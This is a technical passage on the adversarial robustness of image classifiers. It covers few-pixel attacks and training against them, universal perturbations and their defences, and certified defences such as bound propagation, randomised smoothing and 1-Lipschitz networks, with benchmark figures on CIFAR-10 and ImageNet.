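With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the permitted versions of a CIFAR-10 image form a small box around the original. Turning one black pixel white changes each of its three colour values by 1, about 32 times the budget, which puts the image far outside the box. A network can therefore label every image in the box correctly and still mislabel this one. Changing 20 pixels alters up to 60 values and can move the image an ℓ2 distance of 7.7, whereas the corners of the box are 1.74 away.

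Training a linear model against ℓ∞ attacks penalises a large sum of absolute weights, S, but does not penalise concentrating S on a few pixels. This can leave the model vulnerable to few-pixel attacks. An ℓ∞ attack at 8/255 can change the score by at most 0.031S, however the weights are distributed. An attacker who repaints 20 pixels can change it by up to the sum of the absolute weights on those pixels. That sum is only 0.020S if all 3,072 weights are equally large, but if the 20 pixels carry half of the total weight, it is 0.5S, 16 times the effect of the ℓ∞ attack.

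The table shows how well networks trained against various attacks resisted Sparse-AutoAttack in Zhong and Liu's 20-pixel tests on CIFAR-10.

| Attack used in training | Networks | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the 20-pixel attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 93.9% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞, budget 8/255 | 4 | 84.6–92.4% | 5.3–6.7% |
| ℓ2, budget 0.5 | 4 | 89.8–95.2% | 4.9–14.1% |
| ℓ1, budget 12 | 2 | 76.2–80.7% | 16.8–16.9% |
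| Few-pixel attack of 2019 | 2 | 77.5–90.0% | 2.4–4.5% |
| Sparse-PGD | 1 | 84.5% | 36.2% |
| Sparse-PGD with the TRADES loss | 1 | 89.8% | 61.7% |

Under the ℓ1 norm, a budget of 12 lets an attacker change 12 input values by 1 each. Against a linear model, the best such attack changes the values with the largest weights, so training against it discourages large weights on a few inputs. This may be why the ℓ1-trained networks did best among those that were not trained on few-pixel attacks.

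### Training against few-pixel attacks

The two networks trained on the 2019 attack, the projection method from *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, did worse than those trained against ℓ∞ attacks. The projection method is a weak attack because it often gets stuck. The networks kept accuracies of 56.0% and 61.1% under it, but they had learned to resist little else. *Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks* (2022) concluded that adversarial training alone fails against ℓ0 attacks, but the later results suggest that the problem was the attacks used in training.

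Zhong and Liu trained with 20 steps of Sparse-PGD per image. They let the attack change many more pixels in training than in testing (120 versus 20 on CIFAR-10). On a 100-class version of ImageNet, a network trained this way had 61.2% accuracy when the attacker could change 200 pixels, and it was at least as accurate on clean images as an ordinary network. On traffic signs, the training raised accuracy from 0.3% to 85.4% when the attacker could change 600 pixels.

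The protection carries over only partly to patches, where the changed pixels have to lie together. The CIFAR-10 network that was 61.7% accurate against 20 scattered pixels was 26.7% accurate against a single 5 × 5 patch, while a network trained on such patches was 55.9% accurate.

### Few-pixel training in one step

Adversarial training against sparse attacks is slow when it uses twenty attack steps per image. Zhong, Huang and Liu tried a single step in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025). Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 36.2% to zero with the ordinary loss and from 61.7% to 31.0% with the TRADES loss.

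The collapse resembles the catastrophic overfitting of FGSM training but has a different cause. In the ℓ∞ case, the one-step perturbation has the wrong size. To see whether this was also true of few-pixel training, the team shrank the one-step perturbations for a collapsed network to various fractions of their size. The network still labelled at least 69.1% of the images correctly at every fraction tested, compared with 77.5% of clean images, yet Sparse-AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to zero. The one-step attack was choosing the wrong pixels, and changing their brightness could not correct that. Random starts and gradient alignment, which help in ℓ∞ training, therefore did not solve the problem.

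Few-pixel training is also unstable because a slight change in the weights can make a completely different set of pixels the most damaging one. The gradient that training follows then jumps. For two sets of weights θ₁ and θ₂, Zhong and colleagues bound the difference between the gradients of the worst-case loss by

A · ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + B

The first term vanishes as the weights θ₁ and θ₂ approach each other, but B does not. B grows with the distance between the worst perturbations for θ₁ and θ₂. That distance can be much larger under an ℓ0 budget than under the usual budgets for other norms. The measured loss curved more sharply even when the attack could change only one pixel.

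They smoothed the loss by computing part of it on clean images, which do not jump, and by replacing the usual all-or-nothing labels with soft labels based on the network's earlier predictions. Adding soft labels to one-step training with the TRADES loss raised robust accuracy from 31.0% to 61.4%, and adding random noise to the images as well raised it to 63.0%.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Time | Clean accuracy | Sparse-PGD | Sparse-RS | Sparse-AutoAttack |
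|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 steps, TRADES loss | 5 h 30 min | 89.8% | 81.7% | 61.8% | 61.7% |
| 20 steps, with soft labels and noise | 5 h 22 min | 82.2% | 72.2% | 66.1% | 65.5% |
| One step, with soft labels and noise | 50 min | 82.5% | 67.2% | 65.4% | 63.0% |

The one-step network is slightly more robust than the original 20-step one, but its clean accuracy is seven points lower. Its robust accuracy is also more credible, because Sparse-RS and Sparse-PGD are almost equally strong against it, whereas Sparse-RS did far more damage than Sparse-PGD to the original network, a sign of gradient masking. All the robust accuracy figures are still upper bounds, since Zhong and Liu found that Sparse-RS was still improving after 10,000 iterations.

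### Several norms at once

A real attacker can choose between changing every pixel slightly and changing a few pixels a lot. Suppose a network's accuracy is 50% under ℓ∞ attacks, 65% under ℓ2 attacks and 6% under few-pixel attacks. The average is about 40%, but an attacker who can use all three can reduce accuracy to 6% or less.

The obvious defence is to run one attack per norm on every training image, then train on the most damaging result or on all of them. With seven steps each for ℓ∞ and ℓ2 and 20 for ℓ0, finding the worst case and updating the weights takes 35 gradient computations per image, compared with eight for ordinary PGD training. Every further kind of attack adds more computations, and the network has to fit a larger region around each image.

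Talluri ranks robustness to the worst of many attacks as the most important open problem in the field. He summarises an earlier benchmark of 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths, in which worst-case accuracy was lower than random guessing. In his own tests of leading CIFAR-10 models, he found a gap of 23.5 points between average and worst-case robustness. He attributes the lack of progress partly to the work needed to try every combination of attack and budget, and partly to the fact that no architecture resists them all.

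### Fine-tuning on a fixed set of patterns

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found in 2016 that training a network on universal perturbations gave it only limited protection against new ones. They computed ten perturbations for VGG-F, an ImageNet network, and trained it for five more epochs, adding one of the ten to each image with a probability of one half. A new perturbation computed on the fine-tuned network had a fooling ratio of 76.2%, down from 93.7% for the original network. A second round, with ten perturbations computed on the fine-tuned network, gave 80.0%, and further rounds did not improve on 76.2%.

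Fine-tuning on a fixed set of ten universal perturbations fails because a network has many such perturbations, often nearly perpendicular to one another, and learning to ignore one gives little assurance that the network will ignore another. An attacker can therefore search for a new one after training. *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) contrasts this approach with ordinary adversarial training, which succeeds because it generates new perturbations as the weights change.

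### Universal adversarial training

Computing a new universal pattern after every change to the weights would be far too slow. Shafahi and colleagues avoid this by keeping a single pattern v throughout training and improving it a little with every batch. They solve

min over θ of [ max over ‖v‖∞ ≤ ε of the average of J(x + v, y) ]

In PGD training, the maximum is inside the average, so each image has its own perturbation. Here it is outside, so all the images share one. Each batch involves three operations:

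1. Add v to the images and adjust the weights to lower the loss.
2. Compute the gradient of the batch's average loss with respect to v.
3. Add ε times the sign of this gradient to v, then clip every value to between −ε and +ε.

This takes two gradient computations per image, compared with one for ordinary training and eight for seven-step PGD training. A faster version computes both gradients in the same backward pass and takes barely longer than ordinary training.

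Shafahi and colleagues tested each trained network with new patterns computed against it. The table gives their results for a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Training | Gradients per image | Clean accuracy | New universal pattern | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 95.2% | 9.2% | 0.0% |
| FGSM | 2 | 91.4% | 51.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD, seven steps | 8 | 87.3% | 86.1% | 45.8% |
| Universal | 2 | 93.5% | 91.8% | 17.2% |
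| Universal, cheaper version | 1 | 93.5% | 86.1% | not reported |

The method also works on ImageNet at 10/255, though less well. An AlexNet trained this way had 42.0% accuracy under a new perturbation, compared with 3.9% for a normally trained AlexNet, but its accuracy on clean images fell by seven points. The version that needs less computation reached only 28.3% under attack. The accuracy of a much larger ResNet-101 under attack rose from 7.2% to 74.4%. These tests used the team's own gradient-ascent attack from 2018. Gradient aggregation has since produced stronger perturbations on undefended networks, so the hardened networks may be less robust than these figures suggest.

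Attackers can also use universal training. PGD examples computed on a CIFAR-10 network hardened this way transferred unusually well, reducing the accuracy of an FGSM-trained network to 22.7%. Examples computed on an ordinary network reduced it only to 53.9%.

### Why resisting per-image attacks is enough

A network that resists every per-image attack within a budget also resists every universal pattern within that budget. If a pattern v fools the network on some image, then v is itself a successful perturbation of that image. For any v within the budget,

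share of images that v fools ≤ share of images that some permitted perturbation fools

Robustness to universal perturbations does not guarantee robustness to per-image attacks, because a per-image attacker can use a different perturbation for each image. Suppose each of ten images has one damaging perturbation, which does nothing to the other nine. Any single pattern then fools the network on at most one image, whereas a per-image attack fools it on all ten. The universally trained network in the table shows a smaller gap, with 91.8% accuracy under one shared pattern and 17.2% under PGD.

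The inequality holds for true robustness, but measured accuracies can violate it if the per-image attack is weak. The FGSM-trained network had 95.2% accuracy under FGSM but 51.0% under a universal pattern with the same budget. A per-image attack that works properly would have reduced accuracy at least as much as the universal pattern did, suggesting that FGSM was a weak attack on this network. PGD confirmed this by reducing accuracy to zero.

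Resistance to per-image attacks also guarantees resistance to universal perturbations only if the two budgets match. Tests on ImageNet usually limit per-image attacks to 4/255 but allow universal perturbations up to 10/255, so a high RobustBench ranking does not guarantee resistance to the usual universal attack. Shafahi and colleagues argued for a separate defence partly because no ImageNet network at the time could resist per-image attacks at 10/255.

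Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018), in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, found ordinary adversarial training "surprisingly effective" against universal perturbations, but it reduces clean accuracy more than necessary because it trains the network against a stronger attacker. Their method shares each perturbation among several images. The resulting loss is a tighter upper bound on the loss under a universal attack than ordinary adversarial training provides. The method achieved high robustness to universal perturbations with a smaller loss of clean accuracy.

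### The perturbation rectifying network

Akhtar, Liu and Mian (2017), in *Defense against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, kept the classifier's weights fixed and put a second network in front of it to remove the perturbation. They trained this rectifying network on clean and perturbed images so that the classifier would give each rectified image the label it gave the clean original. The 2016 algorithm for computing universal perturbations was too slow to supply more than about a hundred, so they made more by taking random steps in the directions of the existing ones until the result reached the size limit.

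A separate detector examines the difference between the rectifying network's input and output. If it finds signs of a pattern, the classifier receives the rectified image. Otherwise, the classifier receives the original. The defence succeeded on up to 97.5% of images with patterns it had not seen in training.

Those patterns came from the same algorithm as the training patterns. Mopuri and colleagues tested the rectifying network on GoogLeNet and found it less effective against their own patterns, which came from a different algorithm. It cut the fooling ratio of the 2016 algorithm's patterns from 78.5% to 21.4%, but that of the new patterns only from 83.5% to 52.5%. Bilateral smoothing, an ordinary image filter, cut the new patterns' fooling ratio to 22.3%, but it lowered clean accuracy by nine points, while the rectifying network lowered it by one.

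Neither result involves an attacker who computed a perturbation through the rectifying network. Akhtar and colleagues concede in a footnote that such an attacker could do better, because gradients pass through both networks, and they recommend keeping the rectifying network secret. They add that stronger perturbations are easier to detect. However, Carlini and Wagner evaded all ten detectors they tested that year. The 97.5% is therefore weak evidence of white-box robustness.

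### Democratic Training

Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025), in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, start from the observation that a universal pattern lets a few internal features dominate the network's decision. They apply the softmax to the outputs of a late layer and compute the entropy of the result,

H = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

which is low when a few outputs are much larger than the rest. In a ResNet-50, the entropy was 7.1 for clean images and 5.6 for images with a pattern designed to produce one chosen label.

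Their defence repairs a trained network using at most 5% of the training images. It changes each image with gradient steps that lower the entropy, then trains the network to label both the original and the altered image correctly. It never computes a universal pattern. The repair took 19 minutes on average. Patterns computed before the repair produced the attacker's chosen label on 79.4% of images in the seven original networks and 2.8% in the repaired ones. Clean accuracy fell by about two points. Fine-tuning with TRADES gave a similar attack success rate, 2.2%, but lowered clean accuracy by 11 points.

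When Sun and colleagues computed new patterns on six of the repaired networks, the average success rate was 23.6%, with a range of 5.8% to 40.9%. The networks labelled only 48.6% of the altered images correctly. The repair therefore makes a universal attack much harder, but the 2.8% figure applies to attackers who use patterns computed before the repair.

A second test used patterns designed to keep the entropy from falling. Their success rate on the repaired ResNet-50 was at most 0.1%, but they appear to have been computed on the original network. A pattern in the same series with no entropy term also had a success rate of 0.1%, whereas an ordinary pattern recomputed on the repaired network reached 11.5%. A proper adaptive attack would recompute the entropy-aware patterns on the repaired network.

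The defence is weaker against patterns meant to cause any wrong label rather than a specific one. These patterns changed the labels of 90.7% of images before the repair and 30.0% after it, and on VGG-19 they still changed 55.9%. They appear to have been made before the repair, so an attacker with access to the repaired networks would probably do better.

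## Defences with a proved guarantee

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a given distance of an image, called the certified radius, changes the predicted label. Unlike a test, it also covers attacks not yet invented. Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that a model labels correctly with a certificate of at least that radius. *LiST* (2026) points out that the true robust accuracy lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy measured under attack.

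A certificate proves that a label is stable, but the label may still be wrong. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) notes that if a model is confidently wrong about an image, the certificate only guarantees that the model gives nearby images the same wrong label.

Some programs decide exactly whether an adversarial example exists within a budget, but by 2019 none had worked on networks with more than about 100,000 internal units. Larger networks need conservative methods, which may fail to certify an image that is robust.

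### Bound propagation

Bound propagation tracks the set of permitted images through the network layer by layer. The simplest version, interval bounds, stores a lower and an upper bound on each unit's value.

Suppose two pixels have the values 0.5 and 0.4, and the ℓ∞ budget is 0.1. The first pixel can lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and the second between 0.3 and 0.5. A unit that computes 2x₁ − 3x₂ has a lowest value of 0.8 − 1.5 = −0.7 and a highest value of 1.2 − 0.9 = 0.3. After a rectified linear unit, the interval is 0 to 0.3. Repeating this calculation through the remaining layers gives an interval for each logit. If the lowest value of the predicted class's logit is above the highest value of every other logit, no permitted perturbation can change the label.

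The intervals always contain every value a unit can take, but they are often much too wide because they ignore how units depend on one another. If two units both copy a pixel that lies between 0.4 and 0.6, their difference is always zero, but interval arithmetic gives a range of −0.2 to 0.2. Each layer also multiplies the width of an interval by the sum of the absolute weights. If that sum is 3, ten layers can widen an interval by a factor of 59,049. Interval bounds therefore work best on small networks and when the allowed perturbation is small.

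Training can tighten the bounds by including them in the loss, but this restricts what the network can learn. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, list results for CIFAR-10 networks trained in this way:

| ℓ∞ budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 79.8% | 65.9% | 62.7% |
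| 8/255 | 52.0% | 35.7% | 35.3% |

At 8/255, the true robust accuracy must lie between 35.3% and 35.7%, so the certificates miss very few robust images. Robust accuracy is low because the network itself mislabels almost half of the unaltered images. The most robust adversarially trained network has 75.28% accuracy under attack at the same budget, but no one has proved a comparable guarantee for it.

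### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the network at all. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, classify each copy with an ordinary network and return the most common label. If the network gives a noisy copy that label with probability p, and p is above one half, the vote cannot change within an ℓ2 radius of

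R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a share p of the distribution lies. For p = 0.99 this value is 2.33, so with σ = 0.5 the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16.

The proof looks for the worst network that would produce the same p. When an attacker moves the image by δ, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it. The network that loses the most votes is one whose decision boundary is flat and at right angles to δ. After the move, it gives the original label with probability

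Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ)

In the example, a perturbation of length 0.58 lowers this probability from 0.99 to 0.88 at worst, and one of length 1.16 lowers it to 0.5 at worst, where the label can change. For any other network with the same p, the probability stays at least as high as in this worst case. Because the network in use could be the worst case, no one can prove a larger radius from p alone.

This argument requires no assumptions about the network, so it works for networks of any size. It also distinguishes smoothing from the randomised defences that adaptive attacks broke, although some of those used similar noise.

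### Estimating the vote

No one can compute p exactly for a large network, so the certificate relies on sampling. Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label and another 100,000 to estimate its probability. They then replace p with a lower bound that is correct with at least 99.9% probability.

If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies get the winning label, the lower bound is about 0.989 and the radius falls from 1.16 to 1.15. If the program uses only 100 copies and 99 agree, the lower bound is 0.911 and the radius is 0.67. Even if all the copies agree, the certified radius is at most 3.8σ with 100,000 copies and 3.2σ with 10,000.

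Each image's certificate therefore has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would have up to ten wrong certificates on average. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) consider this unacceptable where security is critical, and add that a lower failure rate would need many more copies of each image. The objection about the number of copies seems overstated. If all 100,000 copies get the same vote, reducing the failure probability to one in a million shortens the radius by only about 5%, and doubling the number of copies would restore it. Cohen and colleagues also found that certified accuracy depended little on the failure probability.

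Running time is a bigger obstacle. On a 2018 graphics card, their program took 15 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet image. At that speed, the 50,000 ImageNet validation images would take more than 1,500 hours, so researchers usually certify a small sample. A prediction without a certificate takes only 0.15 seconds with 100 copies of an ImageNet image. The program abstains if the vote is too close, which happened on 12% of ImageNet images with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can force an abstention by making the vote close, even with a perturbation inside the certified radius.

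*RRISE* (2026) trains a second network to predict the vote counts, so each new image needs one pass instead of thousands. It corrects the predictions with conformal calibration, which normally gives a guarantee that holds on average over images like those used for calibration. This is weaker than a guarantee for each image an attacker might choose.

### Choosing the amount of noise

At σ = 0.5, the noise added to a CIFAR-10 image has a typical length of 27.7, about 24 times the certified radius in the example. An ordinary network would label such images badly, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images. Later versions put a diffusion model in front of the classifier to remove the noise.

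More noise permits larger radii but destroys detail. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, measured this on CIFAR-10 with a diffusion model and 10,000 noisy copies per image:

| Noise σ | Accuracy at radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 73.5% | 49.5% | 28.6% | 11.2% |
| 1.0 | 48.0% | 32.2% | 19.3% | 10.3% |

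The zeros in the first row follow from the limit of 3.2σ, which is 0.8 when σ is 0.25.

One version of randomized smoothing chooses the noise level σ separately for each image. An attacker might then try to change the choice of σ instead of the label, so a second smoothed classifier makes that choice and certifies it. The final certified radius is the smaller of the two classifiers' radii, and their failure probabilities add up. Certification takes 22.6 seconds per image, compared with 14.1 for a fixed σ. On ImageNet, the method certified 60.6% of images at radius 0.5, 48.0% at radius 1.0 and 17.0% at radius 2.0. Smoothing with a fixed σ of 0.5 certified more images at the two smaller radii, 64.4% and 52.4%, but none at radius 2.0.

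### Why an ℓ2 certificate means little for ℓ∞

For an image with n values, dividing a certified ℓ2 radius by √n gives a certified ℓ∞ radius, because changing each value by at most ε produces a change with an ℓ2 length of at most ε√n.

| Image | Values | ℓ2 radius | ℓ∞ radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 1.16 | 5.3/255 |
| ImageNet, 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 1.16 | 0.76/255 |

The second certificate gives no guarantee against an ℓ∞ attacker who must save the result as an ordinary image file, because even the smallest change such a file can store, 1/255, exceeds it. Certifying the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 this way would require an ℓ2 radius of 6.1. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5, but only 12% at radius 3.0.

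The ℓ2 certificate is more informative about concentrated changes. A radius of 1.0 covers an attacker who changes one value from black to white, 100 values by 25 out of 255 steps each, or 1,000 values by 8 steps each.

### Networks that cannot amplify a change

A third kind of certificate needs neither sampling nor intervals. A network is 1-Lipschitz if the ℓ2 distance between its outputs for two images is never greater than the distance between the images. The lead of one logit over another can then shrink by at most √2 times the length of the perturbation, so the certified radius is

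R = (largest logit − second-largest logit) / √2

For example, a lead of 0.6 certifies a radius of 0.42, or 108/255. The calculation needs only one ordinary pass through the network, and the guarantee is deterministic.

Ordinary networks amplify input changes so much that a large lead for the top-scoring class does not guarantee that the label will survive a small change. Brau and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 image on which an ordinary network's lead of 10.2 disappeared within a distance of about 0.07, while a 1-Lipschitz network guaranteed the label up to a distance of 0.24.

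Designers build 1-Lipschitz networks mostly from orthogonal weight matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. Keeping matrices orthogonal during training used to be slow. Hu and colleagues update each matrix by multiplying it by a small rotation, which they approximate with a few matrix multiplications. They correct the accumulated errors once per epoch. They also replace convolutions with shifts that move some internal signals one position sideways, up or down. These changes let them train ImageNet networks with up to two billion parameters, whereas most earlier systems had 32 million or fewer.

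Attention, the operation transformers use to compare different parts of their input, has no limit on how much it can amplify a change in that input. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with a certificate based on such a limit at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### Certified accuracies in 2025 and 2026

The table lists some of the highest certified accuracies under the ℓ2 norm. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) lists the CIFAR-10 result for smoothing, which comes from SmoothAdv, a 2019 method that trains the network on adversarial examples.

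| Data | ℓ2 radius | Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.14 (36/255) | 1-Lipschitz | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.28 (72/255) | 1-Lipschitz | 92.7% | 68.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.42 (108/255) | 1-Lipschitz | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | Smoothing | 80.1% | 63.4% |
| ImageNet | 0.14 (36/255) | 1-Lipschitz | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 1-Lipschitz | 41.0% | 22.4% |
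| ImageNet | 1.0 | Smoothing | 74.4% | 52.4% |

Smoothing has the higher certified accuracy at larger radii, and on ImageNet its lead is large. The 1-Lipschitz networks are far cheaper to certify.

Unlike with the intervals at 8/255, the accuracy these certificates guarantee can be well below the accuracy measured under attack. Lai and colleagues tested a 1-Lipschitz CIFAR-10 network with an ℓ∞ attack at 2/255, and it kept 68.8% accuracy. A perturbation of that size can have an ℓ2 length of up to 111/255. The network's certified accuracy was 42.5% at the slightly smaller radius of 108/255, so at most 42.5% of images are certified against this attack. No one knows whether the other 26% that survived are robust or the attack was too weak.

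### Certificates for few-pixel changes

A defence against an attacker who changes a few pixels can hide most of the image at random instead of adding noise. It shows the classifier only k randomly chosen pixels, repeats this many times and takes the majority label. A changed pixel can affect a vote only if it is visible, and the proof holds whatever its new colour.

Suppose the defence shows the classifier 50 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image in each random draw, and the winning label gets 80% of the votes. If an attacker changes five pixels, at least one of them is visible in 22% of the draws. Even if all those votes go to another class, the label still wins with 58%. With seven changed pixels it has at least 50.4%, but with eight this lower bound falls below 50% and the guarantee no longer holds.

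The defence must hide more of the image to guarantee a label against changes to more pixels. If an attacker changes 20 pixels and each draw shows 50, 64% of draws are affected, so even a unanimous vote cannot guarantee the label. Showing 30 pixels reduces this to 45%, but the classifier would then have to give the same label more than 95% of the time while seeing 3% of the image. Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi introduced this method in 2019 and certified more than half of the MNIST test images against any change to eight pixels.

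### Certificates for universal perturbations

A certificate for an individual image also covers any universal perturbation within the certified radius, but the usual universal perturbations for ImageNet, with ℓ2 norms of up to 15.2, are far too large to be covered.

Such certificates also do not account for the fact that a universal attack must use one pattern for all images, so they can understate a network's robustness to these attacks. In 2023, Yi Zeng and colleagues introduced a method that accounts for this constraint by combining bounds on each image's logits with a search for the worst shared pattern. Like bound propagation in general, the method has difficulty with large networks.

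### Errors in the certificate itself

A guarantee proved for exact numbers can fail in a program that rounds them. Brau and colleagues describe a check that found exploitable errors in the code of GloRo, a published method for training and certifying 1-Lipschitz-style networks. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of MNIST test images as robust at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, although many had adversarial examples within that radius.

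The power method, a common way to measure how much a layer amplifies changes, approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early can overstate the certified radius. If the true factor is 2 and the program stops at 1.6, a lead of 0.6 appears to certify a radius of 0.27 instead of 0.21. Other methods approach from above and avoid this error. Brau and colleagues also point out that Hu and colleagues train their network with low-precision arithmetic, so its guarantee depends on how accurately the whole program preserves the orthogonal matrices.

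*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports 76.1% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ1 radius of 3.0, compared with 29.2% for the best earlier method it lists. The new method calculates the effect of noise on a linear approximation of the network instead of sampling the network itself. Its result is comparable with those of other methods only if the proof also bounds the approximation's error.
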